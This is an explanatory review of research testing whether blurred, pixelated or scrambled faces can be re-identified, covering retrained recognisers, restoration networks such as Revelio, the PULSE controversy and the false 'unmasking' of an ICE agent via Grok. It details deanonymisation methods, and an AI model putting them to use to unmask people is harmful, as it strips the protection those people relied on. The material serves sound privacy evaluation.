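Scrambling, another scheme for sharing photos, randomly flips the signs of the numbers JPEG stores for each block of an image and keeps the key to the flips secret. Hao and colleagues were surprised that it failed, but flipping a number's sign doesn't change its size, and the sizes describe much of the texture in each block.

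In the first column, every obfuscated face looks anonymous, and P3 and scrambling appear to protect people better than blurring does. P3 also ranks above pixelation there, but below it in the last column. An informed attacker identified 37% of faces pixelated with 35-pixel blocks, the lowest rate for any of these edits, and 68% of faces protected with P3. A naive test can therefore rank two methods in the wrong order, as well as make an unsafe method look safe.

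The middle column shows whether it helps to keep the obfuscation method secret. Secrecy only partly protected blurred faces. The other network design, ResNet50, identified 43% of them without any training on Gaussian blur, presumably because it had trained on median blur, which has a similar effect. Training on other edits barely helped to identify pixelated faces unless the blocks were small.

The 37% for 35-pixel blocks is surprising, because Hao and colleagues report that such a picture contains only nine distinct values. Nine patches of colour can convey skin tone, hair colour and the brightness of the background, but hardly the shape of a nose. The result may be partly explained by online articles often carrying several photos from one event. If some of these were in the training set and others in the test set, the network could match the lighting or the backdrop. This would still endanger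 somebody whose other photos from the same evening are online, but it would not mean that nine patches identify a face in general.

Hao and colleagues also trained networks to decide whether an obfuscated face and a clear face belong to the same person, as someone might want to do to check a guess about a blurred person on the news. For blur at K = 35, a matching pair scored higher than a non-matching pair 56% of the time without training on blurred faces and 96% of the time with it, where guessing would give 50%. Hao and colleagues value this test because it can, in principle, work on people outside any database, but their experiment did not try that. They split each celebrity's photos between training and test, so the networks had already trained on everyone they had to compare.

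### Retraining on thousands of other people

Despite these results, most studies still used naive tests. Hanisch and colleagues reviewed 49 papers on disguising faces, voices and other personal traits, and found only 8 that had trained a recogniser on disguised data. In their own experiments on faces, they distinguish two ways of adapting to an edit, one of which takes much more effort than the other.

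A modern face recogniser learns in two stages. In pre-training, the network learns from photos of thousands of people which features tell faces apart. In the second stage, the operator adds labelled photos of the people of interest. Anyone can adapt the second stage by obfuscating these labelled photos, without changing the downloaded network. Adapting pre-training means retraining the network on a large collection of obfuscated faces, which need not include the attacker's target.

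Hanisch and colleagues used 1,000 celebrities as the people to identify and another 9,000 for retraining. Each celebrity had 8 to 20 photos, all cropped to the face, with the eyes level, and 224 pixels wide. For each of the 1,000 people to identify, three quarters of the photos went into the gallery and the remaining two to five were used for testing. With 1,000 possible identities, a random guess would be correct 0.1% of the time. They applied ten edits, including an eye bar, a Gaussian blur with K = 101 and several methods that add noise or replace the face.

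The blur was strong. Under the usual rule, K = 101 gives σ = 15.5, or 7% of the picture's width, compared with 4% for the strongest blur in the test by Hao and colleagues. By the formula in the previous section, a pattern with a period of 64 pixels keeps 31% of its contrast and one with a period of 32 pixels keeps about 1%, so little remains except the broad layout of the face.

With obfuscated photos in the gallery but no retraining, all the recognisers scored below 30% on nine of the ten edits. The exception was Fawkes, which alters a photo so slightly that people hardly notice. Hanisch and colleagues then retrained ArcFace, a widely used recognition network, on obfuscated photos of the 9,000 other people. It scored above 60% on blurred photos. Only three edits kept it below 30%: two that replace or average faces, and one that adds noise under a formal privacy rule. On clear photos, the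 retrained network was about as accurate as ordinary ArcFace, so its advantage came from training on obfuscated photos rather than from being a better network overall.

The gap between 30% and 60% matters to anyone reading a protection claim. An evaluator who blurs the gallery to match can truthfully report having tested an attacker who knows the method, yet still miss half of what a retrained network can find. Hanisch and colleagues accept that complete retraining is not always possible, and recommend at least using obfuscated photos in the second stage.

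Training on a higher share of obfuscated photos does not always improve recognition. Hanisch and colleagues also tried mixtures in which 25%, 50% or 75% of the training photos were obfuscated and the rest were clear. Most mixtures did about as well as full parrot training. For DP Snow, which greys out random pixels, the 75% mixture did better, probably because the network could learn facial features from the clear photos and how to cope with missing pixels from the obfuscated ones. For one method that replaces faces, the network trained only on clear photos did best. Since nobody can reliably predict such cases, it is sensible to report the highest score any attacker achieved.

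Hanisch and colleagues deliberately set each of the ten edits strong enough that recognition was low at first, to see how much it would rise under better testing. The scores are therefore not a ranking of the edits, since a weaker eye bar or a larger kernel would have produced a different order.

### Choosing the recognisers

Only 12 of the 49 papers in the review had used more than one recogniser. Researchers usually choose the one that does best on clear photos, but Hanisch and colleagues found that this doesn't reliably predict how well it does on obfuscated ones. Eigenfaces, by then more than 30 years old, was the worst of their recognisers on clear faces, yet it did better than most of the others on blurred faces and on faces with a noisy form of pixelation. This may be because Eigenfaces compares broad patterns of light and dark across the whole face, which blurring mostly preserves,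 whereas networks trained on sharp photos also depend on fine detail.

The researchers recommend using at least a few recognisers that work on different principles. Three networks of similar design, trained on similar photos, may all fail for the same reason, which would make their agreement misleading. The researchers used several networks, Eigenfaces and a program that uses only the positions of 478 points on the face. It makes sense to include the retrained network in every such selection, because it performed far better than the others.

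### Choosing the people and reporting chance

Hanisch and colleagues want tests of obfuscation to use a small group of people, preferably ones who look very different from one another, because a small group contains fewer lookalikes. Tests of face recognition normally use as many people as possible.

Hanisch and colleagues repeatedly halved their group of 1,000 until three people remained, drawing ten random groups of each size. As the groups shrank, scores rose for every edit, and for most edits they rose by more than the higher chance level could explain. Scores also varied more between draws, so a result from a single small group is weak evidence. They then compared several ways of picking people who are easy to distinguish. Picking people of different age and sex worked well only for larger groups. Two methods worked better: picking people whose obfuscated photos have embeddings far apart,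 and picking those a recogniser identifies most often in obfuscated photos. For groups of 15 to 500 people, both raised the average score by more than 10% over the best random draw.

The second method selects people the recogniser has already identified correctly, which partly explains its higher scores. This is acceptable for measuring how badly the edit can fail for the most recognisable people, but the result should not be quoted as the risk for an average person in the pictures. For very small groups, Hanisch and colleagues advise also testing random draws, because the best of these sometimes scored higher than the groups their method selected.

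Small groups make it essential to report chance level next to every score. It is 0.1% for 1,000 people, 0.8% for 125 and 33% for three. For the edit that resisted recognition best, Hanisch and colleagues report about 60% with three random people and about 90% with three selected ones. A reader who saw only the 60% might think that this edit had failed as badly as the blur, which had a similar score with 1,000 people. One way to compare such figures is to calculate how much of the distance between guessing and perfection the recogniser covered:

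(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

For 60% accuracy with three people, the formula gives (0.60 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.4. With 1,000 people, it gives about 0.6. The formula corrects for lucky guesses but does not make the tasks equally hard, so the result still has to include the number of people.

Test results should also include the score on clear photos, because it shows how good the recogniser was to begin with. McPherson and colleagues got almost the same accuracy, just under 58%, for pixelated celebrities and for portraits blurred by YouTube. For the celebrities, that is about 300 times chance and three quarters of the network's accuracy on clear photos. For the portraits, it is 23 times chance and about three fifths of the accuracy on clear ones. Quoting only "58%" for both leaves out that the celebrity network had to choose from 13 times as many names.

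### A recent test on digits

In 2025, Mahloujifar and colleagues ran a similar test on pictures of single digits, because they considered it unethical to try to recognise real people in obfuscated photos. Under their stronger blur, a classifier trained on clear images identified 13% of handwritten digits correctly, while one trained on blurred images identified 96%. For photographs of house numbers, the corresponding scores were 30% and 72%. The difference between training on clear and on obfuscated images therefore also appears in recent experiments and with subjects other than faces.

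Pixelation hid the digits better. Reducing the house numbers to a grid of 4 by 4 blocks cut the trained classifier's accuracy to 55%, a 2 by 2 grid to 24% and a single colour to 19.6%. The classifier probably learned nothing from the single colour and always answered "1", the most common digit in house numbers, which would explain why it beat the 10% expected from random guessing among ten digits. If so, the 2 by 2 grid revealed very little about the digits, since it raised accuracy by only about 4 percentage points over that strategy.

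Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that pixelation with suitable settings is a good alternative to blur. Their results support this for house numbers, because digits in photographs vary in typeface, colour and angle, and four patches of colour cannot separate these from a digit's shape. But faces also differ in skin tone and hair colour, which survive in a very coarse grid. Given nine values per picture, the networks Hao and colleagues trained still picked the right celebrity out of 530 about a third of the time.

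## Testing whether the original face can be restored

An attacker with a blurred picture can restore the face first and then use ordinary recognition software to compare it with a gallery of clear photos, instead of retraining a recogniser. Todt and colleagues expected this to work better for many edits, because recognition networks aren't designed for obfuscated faces. Networks trained on huge numbers of clear photos are easy to download, and restoration lets the attacker use them unchanged.

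An edit can therefore resist a retrained recogniser and still be reversible. A recogniser that works through small neighbourhoods of pixels may learn little from retraining on the shuffled portraits described earlier, because shuffling can put an eye next to a piece of chin. But once software has moved the squares back, any recogniser can use the portrait.

Restoring a face does not add any information about who is in the picture. Restoration is itself an edit, and by the inequality in the previous section, no edit can make two people easier to tell apart. A perfect recogniser trained on blurred faces would therefore do at least as well as any attacker who restores them first. But real recognisers are far from perfect, and an evaluator who has run only a parrot test cannot know how much identifying information it missed. A restoration test gives the evaluator a second chance to find that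 information.

### Learning from pairs of pictures

The attacker needs pairs of pictures, each with a clear photo and its obfuscated version. Anyone who can run the edit can make these pairs from clear photos of other people. In the tests by Todt and colleagues, the attacker doesn't know which edit is used. Their example is a social network that hides faces before it shows pictures to anyone. The attacker uploads clear photos and gets the obfuscated versions back.

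Let y be a clear photo, B(y) its obfuscated version and R the restoration network. Training adjusts R to make the average of

d(R(B(y)), y)

over all the pairs as small as possible, where d measures how much two pictures differ. In the process, the network learns both how the edit changes a face and what faces generally look like. It can then process an obfuscated photo of somebody who appears in none of the pairs. A careful test uses different people for training and testing, since otherwise the network might simply reproduce a face it had memorised.

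A small d does not mean that the network has recovered the person's identity. A smooth, average-looking face can be close to the original at most pixels and still resemble nobody in particular, and a sharp, convincing portrait can show the wrong person. Todt and colleagues therefore ignore how good the restored pictures look. They give them to recognition software with a gallery of clear photos, count how often it finds the right person, and compare this with the score on the unrestored pictures. (For training they did use a measure of visual similarity. They accept that a measure of identity might have worked better, which would make their results an underestimate.)

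*Evaluating Image Obfuscation under DL-Assisted Privacy Attacks* combined restoring and recognising faces before *Fantômas* did, and also used celebrity photos. It covers attackers who restore faces, attackers who recognise them directly and attackers who do both, and describes how the risk grows with what the attacker already knows. In *Fantômas*, Todt and colleagues contributed by applying one restoration method to a wide range of edits.

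### One restoration network for fifteen edits

Todt and colleagues took their photos from CelebA, a large public collection of celebrity photos. They chose the 5,000 people with the most photos, about 27 each, and cropped every photo to a levelled face 224 pixels wide. They used photos of 4,500 people to train the restoration networks, 300 for the test, and the remaining 200 for edits that blend several faces. The gallery held about 6,000 clear photos, about 20 per test person. With 300 names, a random guess would be right 0.33% of the time.

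The 15 edits included an eye bar, blur, pixelation, random noise and two ways of shuffling a picture. Others added a semi-transparent overlay, altered the photo almost invisibly, or applied a formal privacy rule. The last four replaced the face or averaged it with other people's. Todt and colleagues trained a separate copy of their network for each edit and tested the restored faces with four recognisers.

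Eleven of the 15 edits were at least partly reversible, but to very different degrees. Restoration brought accuracy close to the level for clear photos with DP Snow and helped very little with DP Samp, though both methods have a formal guarantee. For the four irreversible edits, which replace or average faces, accuracy after restoration by Todt and colleagues' own network never exceeded 15%. That would still be about 45 times chance, so an edit can be irreversible in this sense without making everyone anonymous.

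Todt and colleagues measure reversibility by how much restoration improves on naive recognition, relative to the accuracy on clear photos. This captures the gain from restoring a face rather than the privacy an edit gives. An edit that hid nothing would show no reversibility, because naive recognition would already work and restoration would have nothing to add. Someone deciding whether to release a picture therefore needs to know the recognition accuracy itself.

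The count also depends on the settings. Each edit appeared at only one strength, and the blur was fairly weak, with σ at 2.1% of the picture's width. This simple network might have recovered little from a much stronger blur, as Zhai and colleagues later found.

The result for replaced faces does not hold for all software that generates them. In *HYDRO*, Rosberg, Štruc and colleagues (2026) trained restoration networks against five methods that produce a new face by altering the original. Recognition software matched almost none of the altered faces before restoration, but afterward it matched 72% to 100% on average, depending on the method and how strict the threshold was.

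### General and specialised restoration

Some restoration programs are designed for one kind of damage, such as blur from a shaking camera. Todt and colleagues built a general network that learns from pairs of pictures, whatever the edit. They expected specialised programs, where these existed, to do better. On the shuffled portraits, a program that worked out where each square had gone did beat the general network, but only slightly.

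For Gaussian blur, by contrast, the general network and Pix2Pix, the older general-purpose network, outperformed specialised deblurring, though neither matched the accuracy on clear photos. Specialised deblurring still raised accuracy above both naive and parrot recognition. Todt and colleagues attribute the general networks' advantage to training. These networks had trained only on faces, whereas deblurring programs are often meant for photographs of any kind and so contain less information about where an eye should be.

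An attacker who can run an edit on a large set of photos doesn't need specialised software to reverse it. This matters for new or unusual edits, because a vendor may say that no such software exists for its method, and for many of the 15 edits none did.

When Todt and colleagues compared restoration with parrot recognition, however, they put obfuscated photos in the gallery without retraining the recognisers. As the previous section showed, retraining can roughly double the score on a strong blur. Restoration often beat this weaker kind of parrot test, but it is unclear whether it would have beaten a fully retrained recogniser.

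### Training on the wrong faces or the wrong edit

Todt and colleagues examined how closely the training pairs had to match the pictures under attack. They trained their network on DigiFace-1M, a collection of computer-generated portraits of people who do not exist, and tested it on the CelebA celebrities. It still worked well for most edits. An attacker could therefore train a restoration network without collecting photos of real people, and would need such photos only for the gallery.

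Training the networks on a different edit from the one used on the test photos lowered the restoration scores much more. Todt and colleagues blurred the test photos with K = 29 and tried to restore them with networks trained on blur with K = 21, 25, 29, 33 and 37, as well as on noise, DP Snow and pixelation. The network trained on K = 29 did best, and the scores fell as the training edit became less similar to the test edit.

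An evaluator can easily mistake this drop for protection. If the picture was blurred with K = 29 and the evaluator trains on K = 37, the evaluator will get a lower result than an attacker who uses the right setting. Keeping the setting secret would help only if nobody could work it out from the picture, and with Gaussian blur an attacker can easily do so.

### When restoring makes matching worse

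Four edits protected identity better against restoration than against a recogniser with obfuscated photos in its gallery: the eye bar, the two programs that replace faces (DeepPrivacy and CIAGAN), and k-Same-Eigen, one of the two methods that average faces. Even naive recognition worked almost as well on these edits as recognition of the restored faces. All four edits remove large parts of the face, which the network has to fill in using general patterns learned from other faces. Todt and colleagues conclude that a wrong feature harms recognition more than a missing one.

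With an eye bar, for example, the nose, mouth and jaw are still the person's own. If the network fills in somebody else's eyes, the recogniser compares those too, which makes a match to the wrong person more likely. An evaluator who tested the eye bar only by restoring the face would overestimate how well it hides identity, so both kinds of test are needed.

### Reversing a blur without any training

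Mahloujifar and colleagues restored pictures without training a network. Their software starts from random noise and keeps adjusting this trial picture until blurring it gives the published picture. In symbols, it looks for the x that minimises

‖y − B(x)‖

where y is now the published blurred picture and B the blur. This requires exact knowledge of the software that made the blur, including how it rounds and where the blurred area begins and ends. Mahloujifar and colleagues call that a strong assumption. But some obfuscation code is public, and they point out that an attacker may be able to guess the outline of the blurred area.

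Rounding might be expected to prevent this. One popular image library blurs a picture several times in each direction and rounds after every pass, so some detail is gone for good. Mahloujifar and colleagues reproduced all these steps in their own software and still got a good approximation of the original. They illustrate this with faces, but measured it only on digits and licence plates. They gave the restored pictures to software that had trained on clear ones:

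| Pictures | Blur | Correct before restoration | Correct after restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Weaker | 48% | 80% |
| Handwritten digits | Stronger | 13% | 59% |
| House numbers | Weaker | 57% | 84% |
| House numbers | Stronger | 30% | 55% |
| Licence plates | Weaker | 35% | 88% |
| Licence plates | Stronger | 26% | 60% |

(The blurs on the licence plates were much weaker for the size of the picture than those on the digits, so the rows are not comparable across types of picture. The plate reader also got 22% of characters right when the whole plate was a single colour, which makes 22% the score for knowing nothing.)

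Restoration failed completely on pixelated images. House numbers reduced to a grid of 4 by 4 blocks scored 26% both before and after the attempt. Pixelating a pixelated picture again doesn't change it, so the pixelated picture is already a perfect solution and the software doesn't search further. The original is also a perfect solution, but so are countless pictures that look nothing like it.

This is weaker evidence for pixelation than it seems. A network trained on faces can favour solutions that look like a face, and Todt and colleagues did find pixelation with 16 blocks along each side partly reversible. Failure to restore a picture also does not mean that the information has gone, since Mahloujifar and colleagues' own parrot test reached 55% on the same grid.

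The parrot test also beat restoration on handwritten digits with the stronger blur, by 96% to 59%. A classifier has plenty to learn from when there are only ten digits and thousands of examples of each. Faces are harder because there are many more people to tell apart and few photos of each.

### Restoring heavily blurred faces

The highest scores for blurred faces come from *Revelio*, the final version of a 2025 paper by Zhai, Wang and colleagues. This version, published in the proceedings of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, has a new title, which is also the name of their system.

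Revelio uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. Such a network learns to remove random noise. During training, the software mixes a clear photo y with noise ε:

yₜ = √γ · y + √(1 − γ) · ε

When γ is close to 1, the mixture looks almost like the photo, and when it is close to 0, it is nearly pure noise. The network f has to work out which noise went in, so training minimises

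‖f(x, yₜ, γ) − ε‖²

A diffusion model creates a picture by starting with pure noise and removing a little at a time. An ordinary one trained on portraits would produce a random face. Revelio's network also receives the blurred photo at every step, which steers the result towards a face that fits the blur.

Each attempt starts from different noise, so the same blurred picture gives a somewhat different face every time. Zhai and colleagues therefore restore each picture repeatedly. A recogniser finds the gallery photo most similar to each restored face, and the name that comes up most often is the answer. The software then trains a little more on gallery photos of that person to improve the final portrait. This training makes the portrait look more like the person already named, so its likeness to them is not evidence that the name is right.

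The test used portraits 256 pixels wide from CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution set of celebrity photos. Zhai and colleagues trained the network on 28,000 pictures of 6,084 people and also used these pictures as the gallery, so a random guess would be right about 0.016% of the time. They blurred 97 other photos of 50 of these people and compared Revelio with earlier methods. They trained two of these methods, parrot recognition and Todt and colleagues' network Fantômas, on images with the same blur as the test photos. GFP-GAN, DifFace and PULSE improve poor-quality photos and were not designed to preserve identity.

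| Method | Light blur, K = 37 | Heavy blur, K = 81 |
|---|---|---|
| No restoration | 38.1% | 0% |
| Parrot recognition | 60.8% | 51.5% |
| Fantômas | 35.0% | 8.0% |
| GFP-GAN | 26.8% | 1.0% |
| DifFace | 37.1% | 1.0% |
| PULSE | 0% | 0% |
| Revelio | 100% | 95.9% |

A naive test of the heavy blur would have shown the 0% in the top row. An evaluator would probably have approved the blur on that result, and would have felt even more confident after trying several restoration programs and getting 8% at best. The parrot test would have given a clear warning, though it detected only about half of what the pictures revealed.

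Some programs did worse than no restoration. With the light blur, the recogniser identified 37 of the 97 people from the blurred pictures. It identified 34 after Fantômas and 36 after DifFace, differences too small to mean anything. After GFP-GAN it identified only 26, and after PULSE none. The blurred pictures still had enough of the real face to match, but PULSE had replaced it with a sharper face that belonged to someone else. If a person runs a blurred picture through a photo-enhancement app and can't recognise the result, that is therefore almost no evidence that the blur is safe.

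### How far the 95.9% can be generalised

Revelio correctly identified 93 of the 97 people under the heavy blur. If the photos were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be about 90% to 98%. The uncertainty is somewhat larger because there were roughly two photos of each person, and someone with a distinctive face is likely to be identified both times. The main finding still holds, because the comparable interval without restoration ends at about 4%.

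The figure comes from CelebA-HQ, a set of sharp, tightly cropped portraits in which the celebrities mostly face the camera. It may not apply to a face at the edge of a protest photo, half turned away and 40 pixels wide. Zhai and colleagues also tested LFW, an older collection with lower resolution and more varied angles, but they used only front-facing pictures. Accuracy was 70.6% on 150 photos of 50 people under the heavy blur.

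The people in the main test also had unusually many photos in the gallery, with an average of 19 each and a minimum of 12, compared with an average of about five across the whole collection. Zhai and colleagues report that accuracy fell when they used only three to five photos, but give no figure. The 95.9% result therefore may not apply to a private individual with a single passport photo on file. However, a social network may well hold 19 photos of an ordinary user, and Zhai and colleagues name such platforms among the potential attackers, along with authoritarian governments and AI companies.

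Those photos did more than fill the gallery. The restoration network had trained on them too, unlike the network in *Fantômas*, which had trained only on other people. Diffusion models partly memorise their training pictures, and Zhai and colleagues exploit this deliberately. A network that has trained on a woman's other portraits can paint in her eyes from those, even if the blur has removed them from the picture under attack. So the 95.9% measures what the blurred picture and the attacker's other photos reveal together. It would be wrong to conclude that the eyelashes were still somewhere in the blur. (What happens when the person is missing from the database is the subject of the next section.)

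At K = 81, the "heavy" blur has a σ of 4.9% of the width of these portraits, which is less than the roughly 7% for the blur on which Hanisch and colleagues' retrained recogniser still scored above 60%. The light blur, at 2.3%, is close to the one in *Fantômas*. *FDeID-Toolbox* (2026), a software package for hiding faces, blurs with K = 51 by default, which gives σ = 8.0. On a portrait of the same size, this blur would fall between the one that Revelio defeated every time and the one it defeated 96% of the time.

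Zhai and colleagues did not test any blur stronger than K = 81. They reason that a heavier blur would make training more demanding but should not make restoration impossible, as long as the blurred picture still depends on the original in some way. That condition is too weak. A picture blurred to the average colour of the face still depends on the original, but a great many people share that colour. Picking one of 6,084 people takes about 12.6 bits of useful information, and more training cannot make up the difference if the picture holds only three or four. The experiment shows that a blur that looks heavy can be far too weak, but it does not establish how strong a blur would be enough.

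### When the attacker does not know the strength of the blur

In the main test, Zhai and colleagues trained Revelio on the same blur it had to reverse. An attacker who finds a picture online would first have to work out the kernel size. Zhai and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate it, using photos blurred with every odd size from 1 to 81, and its estimates were off by 0.93 on average.

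Kernel sizes go up in steps of two, so an average error of 0.93 could mean that just over half the estimates were exact and the rest were off by one step. Errors that small would hardly matter, because a restoration network trained on K = 81 still produced faces resembling the originals when the true value was anywhere from 75 to 87, or about 7% either way in terms of σ. Zhai and colleagues tested this with 50 photos and one attempt per photo. They measured how closely the restored faces resembled the originals, but did not count how many the recogniser named correctly.

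They also blurred a picture with a kernel size of K = 27 and σ = 6, to test software that doesn't follow the standard rule linking the two. The estimate was K = 39, which corresponds to σ = 6.2 under the standard rule, so it was close to the true amount of blur. Restoration with the network for K = 37 (σ = 5.9) then worked. A blur with different widths in the two directions gave a similar result. These were single examples, but they fit the mathematics, because σ largely determines which details survive. Changing the kernel size while keeping a similar σ is unlikely to protect anyone.

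### Noise, compression and other countermeasures

Zhai and colleagues also tried to disrupt their own system by further processing pictures with the light blur, where Revelio had been right every time. In one case they replaced the Gaussian blur with a box blur, which gives every pixel under the kernel the same weight.

| Countermeasure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Turning the picture upside down | 87.6% |
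| Adding random noise | 0% |
| JPEG compression | 0% |
| Box blur instead of Gaussian blur | 0% |

Three of the four appear to give complete protection. Zhai and colleagues tested one of them, JPEG compression, by training Revelio further on pictures that they had blurred and then compressed. Accuracy rose from 0% to 88.7%. Most of the protection that compression seemed to give had come from a mismatch between the training and test pictures. Todt and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained on the wrong edit.

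Zhai and colleagues did not retrain against noise or box blur, so those two zeros are not evidence of safety. A box blur is another fixed average over neighbouring pixels, and an attacker can make training pairs with it just as easily. Recognisers may not even need those pairs, since training Hao and colleagues' network on one kind of blur helped it with another.

Noise is a more serious obstacle because it destroys information. Its standard deviation in this test was 0.1, or about 25 grey levels if the pixel values ran from 0 to 1. Suppose the light and dark parts of a pattern in the face differ by 100 grey levels. By the formula given earlier, the light blur reduces this difference to about 7 levels if the pattern repeats every 16 pixels, which is too little to distinguish from the noise at any single pixel. If the pattern repeats every 32 pixels, about 51 levels remain, and software can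 easily detect them by averaging neighbouring pixels. The noise probably makes some faces harder to identify, but 0% is not a believable estimate of an adapted attacker's success rate.

The blurred pictures in the main test had not been compressed as JPEGs, one of the most common formats for photos online. Without the extra training, Revelio would probably fail on many of the blurred faces that people have published. A determined attacker would add the training, but the 88.7% figure applies only to light blur. Zhai and colleagues did not test faces that were both heavily blurred and compressed. The figure for those might be well below 95.9%, because compression rounds off faint patterns and heavy blur leaves more patterns faint.

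Zhai and colleagues suggest that defenders could choose the extra processing at random for each picture and keep the choice secret, which would make it harder to prepare a network in advance. This may not work for long, because their kernel estimator succeeded and a network may be able to estimate other settings from the picture too. They see little point in competing with attackers this way when a solid box over the whole face leaves nothing to restore.

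Before publishing, Zhai and colleagues sent their findings to several companies and software projects. Apple and Adobe said they had received the report and their security teams were looking into it. PyTorch replied that its blur function had no inherent flaw, because it had never advertised the function as a privacy tool. The researchers accept the point and have since written to the makers of four photo apps that do advertise blurring for privacy. They had not received a reply when they wrote the final version of the paper.

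## When a restored face belongs to the wrong person

A generative model returns a sharp face even when the blurred picture contains too little information to show what the person looked like. The main objection to restoration results is therefore that the software may have invented the face. Invention cannot explain Revelio's scores in the previous section, which were thousands of times higher than chance. But someone who restores a single blurred picture cannot tell a faithful result from an invented one, because both look equally convincing.

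### Why many faces fit the same picture

*PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) describes software that enlarges tiny portraits. In the most extreme test, it took them from 16 by 16 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024, so each original pixel was replaced by 4,096 new ones. The software searches the faces that StyleGAN, an image generator, can produce until it finds one that shrinks to the same small portrait, rather than sharpening the portrait itself. The face it finds depends on where the search starts, and the paper shows visibly different people who all shrink to the same picture.

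This undermines the obvious check of blurring a restored face again and comparing it with the published picture. A mismatch would rule the face out, but a match is weak evidence that it is the right one, because many wrong faces would match too.

Let x be the obfuscated picture, B the edit, and P(y) how common a face y is in the training photos. If x is all that the software has to go on, the probability that y is the original is

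P(y | x) = P(y) / Σ P(y′)

where the sum covers every face y′ for which B(y′) = x. The picture settles which faces are in the sum, and the training photos settle how much each one counts. Suppose a coarse picture fits a light-skinned face in shadow as well as a dark-skinned face in bright light, and the first kind is nine times as common in the training photos. Software that picks faces in proportion to these weights will return a light-skinned face nine times out of ten. Software that always picks the likeliest kind will do so every time.

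The blur in older restoration networks' output at least hinted at uncertainty. Menon and colleagues show that a network trained to minimise the average squared error per pixel does best by returning the average of all the faces that fit the input, which is blurry wherever those faces differ. PULSE avoids this blur by producing a single face that fits. Forty people rated the quality of its faces at 3.60 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.74 for real photos, but the ratings measured only how good the pictures looked.

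### The dispute over PULSE

In June 2020 an easy-to-run version of PULSE spread online, and a Twitter user gave it a pixelated portrait of Barack Obama, which it turned into the face of a white man. According to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't)* (2020), it also produced white-looking faces for the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

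Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed the training photos and said that the same system would make everyone look African if it had been trained on photos from Senegal. Timnit Gebru, who studies fairness in AI, objected that the harm could not be reduced to biased data. Other researchers added that software can amplify an imbalance in its training data, and LeCun then listed several other causes, including the model's design, according to the online magazine The Gradient. The artist Mario Klingemann searched StyleGAN differently and got more varied faces for the same pixelated image of Obama. He told The Verge that "probably millions of possible faces" would reduce to the same pixels.

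Menon and colleagues responded by adding a section on bias to their paper. They cite an analysis in which 72.6% of StyleGAN's faces looked white and 10.1% Black. PULSE found a face that fitted for 79% of photos of Black people and 83% of photos of white people, a gap they considered too small to be the main cause. Extra random starting points did not help in their tests. This is hard to reconcile with Klingemann's result, although Klingemann used a different search method.

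The apparent ethnicity of a restored face can come from the software rather than the person photographed. This weakens a claim by anlen and Ivens, who ran a published photo of two children with blurred faces through commercial "refocusing" tools. They write that the plausible face the tools produced narrowed the children's anonymity even if it was wrong, because it suggested age, gender and ethnicity. But if those suggestions are wrong, they mislead anyone trying to identify the children.

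Restoring the picture several times is only a partial safeguard. Features that change between attempts are probably invented, but those that stay the same may still come from the training photos.

### The "unmasked" immigration agent

On 7 January 2026 an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good, 37, in Minneapolis. The agent wore a mask in the eyewitness videos. According to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026), users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to "unmask" the agent. A realistic picture of a man without a mask began to circulate that evening with the name Steve Grove. The fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) found several versions of the picture and traced them to screenshots from a video of the masked agent.

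The name was wrong, and NPR and the *Minnesota Star Tribune* identified the agent as Jonathan Ross. By the next morning, people online were directing their anger at two uninvolved men. One was Steven Grove, who owned a gun shop in Missouri and woke to find his Facebook page under attack. PolitiFact said he resembled the generated face, but he told them he had never been to Minnesota. The other was Steve Grove, the publisher of the *Star Tribune*, which said it believed it was facing a "coordinated online disinformation campaign".

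Cooper and Farid (2026) write that the generated picture led to the misidentification. NPR could not immediately establish where the name came from, so it may not have come from a face search, and the picture may only have made a rumour look credible. anlen and Ivens cite the case as an example of AI turning a non-identifying picture into an identifying one, but the identification that spread was false.

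The case prompted Cooper and Farid to measure how well commercial chatbots can unmask people. They collected an official portrait of each of 91 US senators and a press photo of the same senator wearing a face mask. They had ChatGPT and Gemini replace the mask with a generated lower face, then used the face recognition network ArcFace to compare the results with the portraits.

| Pictures compared | Average cosine similarity |
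|---|---|
| Two photos of the same person | 0.71 |
| Senator unmasked by ChatGPT, and portrait | 0.41 |
| Senator unmasked by Gemini, and portrait | 0.37 |
| Two people of the same gender and race | 0.04 |

Grok averaged 0.51, but on an easier test. It had to complete 80 portraits with the lower half cut off, and ArcFace compared each result with the original photo, so the lighting and pose were identical.

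With a threshold that allows one false match in 100 comparisons, 8.1% of the unmasked senators failed to match their own portraits. At one false match in a million, 52.3% failed. Cooper and Farid estimated the stricter threshold from a bell curve because their 400 comparison faces form fewer than 80,000 pairs. Results also varied between attempts, with similarities from 0.29 to 0.54 when ChatGPT unmasked the same photo of one senator 100 times. The one-in-a-million threshold is about 0.42 by Cooper and Farid's figures, so roughly half of these attempts would have matched.

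Cooper and Farid conclude that such tools are unsuitable for identifying anyone. But the result is alarming for people who rely on a mask to stay anonymous, because nearly half of the digitally unmasked senators matched even at the strictest threshold. Some of these matches may be due to the eyes and forehead, which the masks left visible, and some to senators' photos in the chatbots' training data. Cooper and Farid give no scores for the masked photos before editing, so it is unclear whether the generated half of the face helped or hurt the matching.

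### Testing with people missing from the gallery

To measure how often software names someone when it should name nobody, an evaluator has to include people who are missing from the gallery, which a closed-set test does not do. The evaluator sets a maximum distance between embeddings for a match and counts how many of the missing people are falsely matched to someone in the gallery. The evaluator also has to report how many people in the gallery the threshold rejects, since a threshold strict enough to reject everyone would produce no false matches.

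Zhai and colleagues ran such a test on Revelio with the heavy blur. They used 97 photos of 91 people who appeared in neither the gallery nor the training photos, and 97 photos of people who did. Revelio restored each picture 50 times, and the software measured the shortest distance between any of the 50 faces and any gallery photo. If this distance was above 0.43, the software classified the person as unknown.

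With the threshold, Revelio correctly labeled 92% of the photos of people missing from the gallery as unknown. It matched the other 8%, about eight photos, to somebody else. The threshold also rejected 12% of the photos of people who were in the gallery, so Revelio could correctly identify at most 88% of those photos, compared with the 95.9% it identified when it always returned a match.

With only 97 photos, the 95% confidence interval for the false-match rate runs from about 4% to 15%. The true rate may well be in the upper part of that range, because Zhai and colleagues chose the threshold using the same photos.

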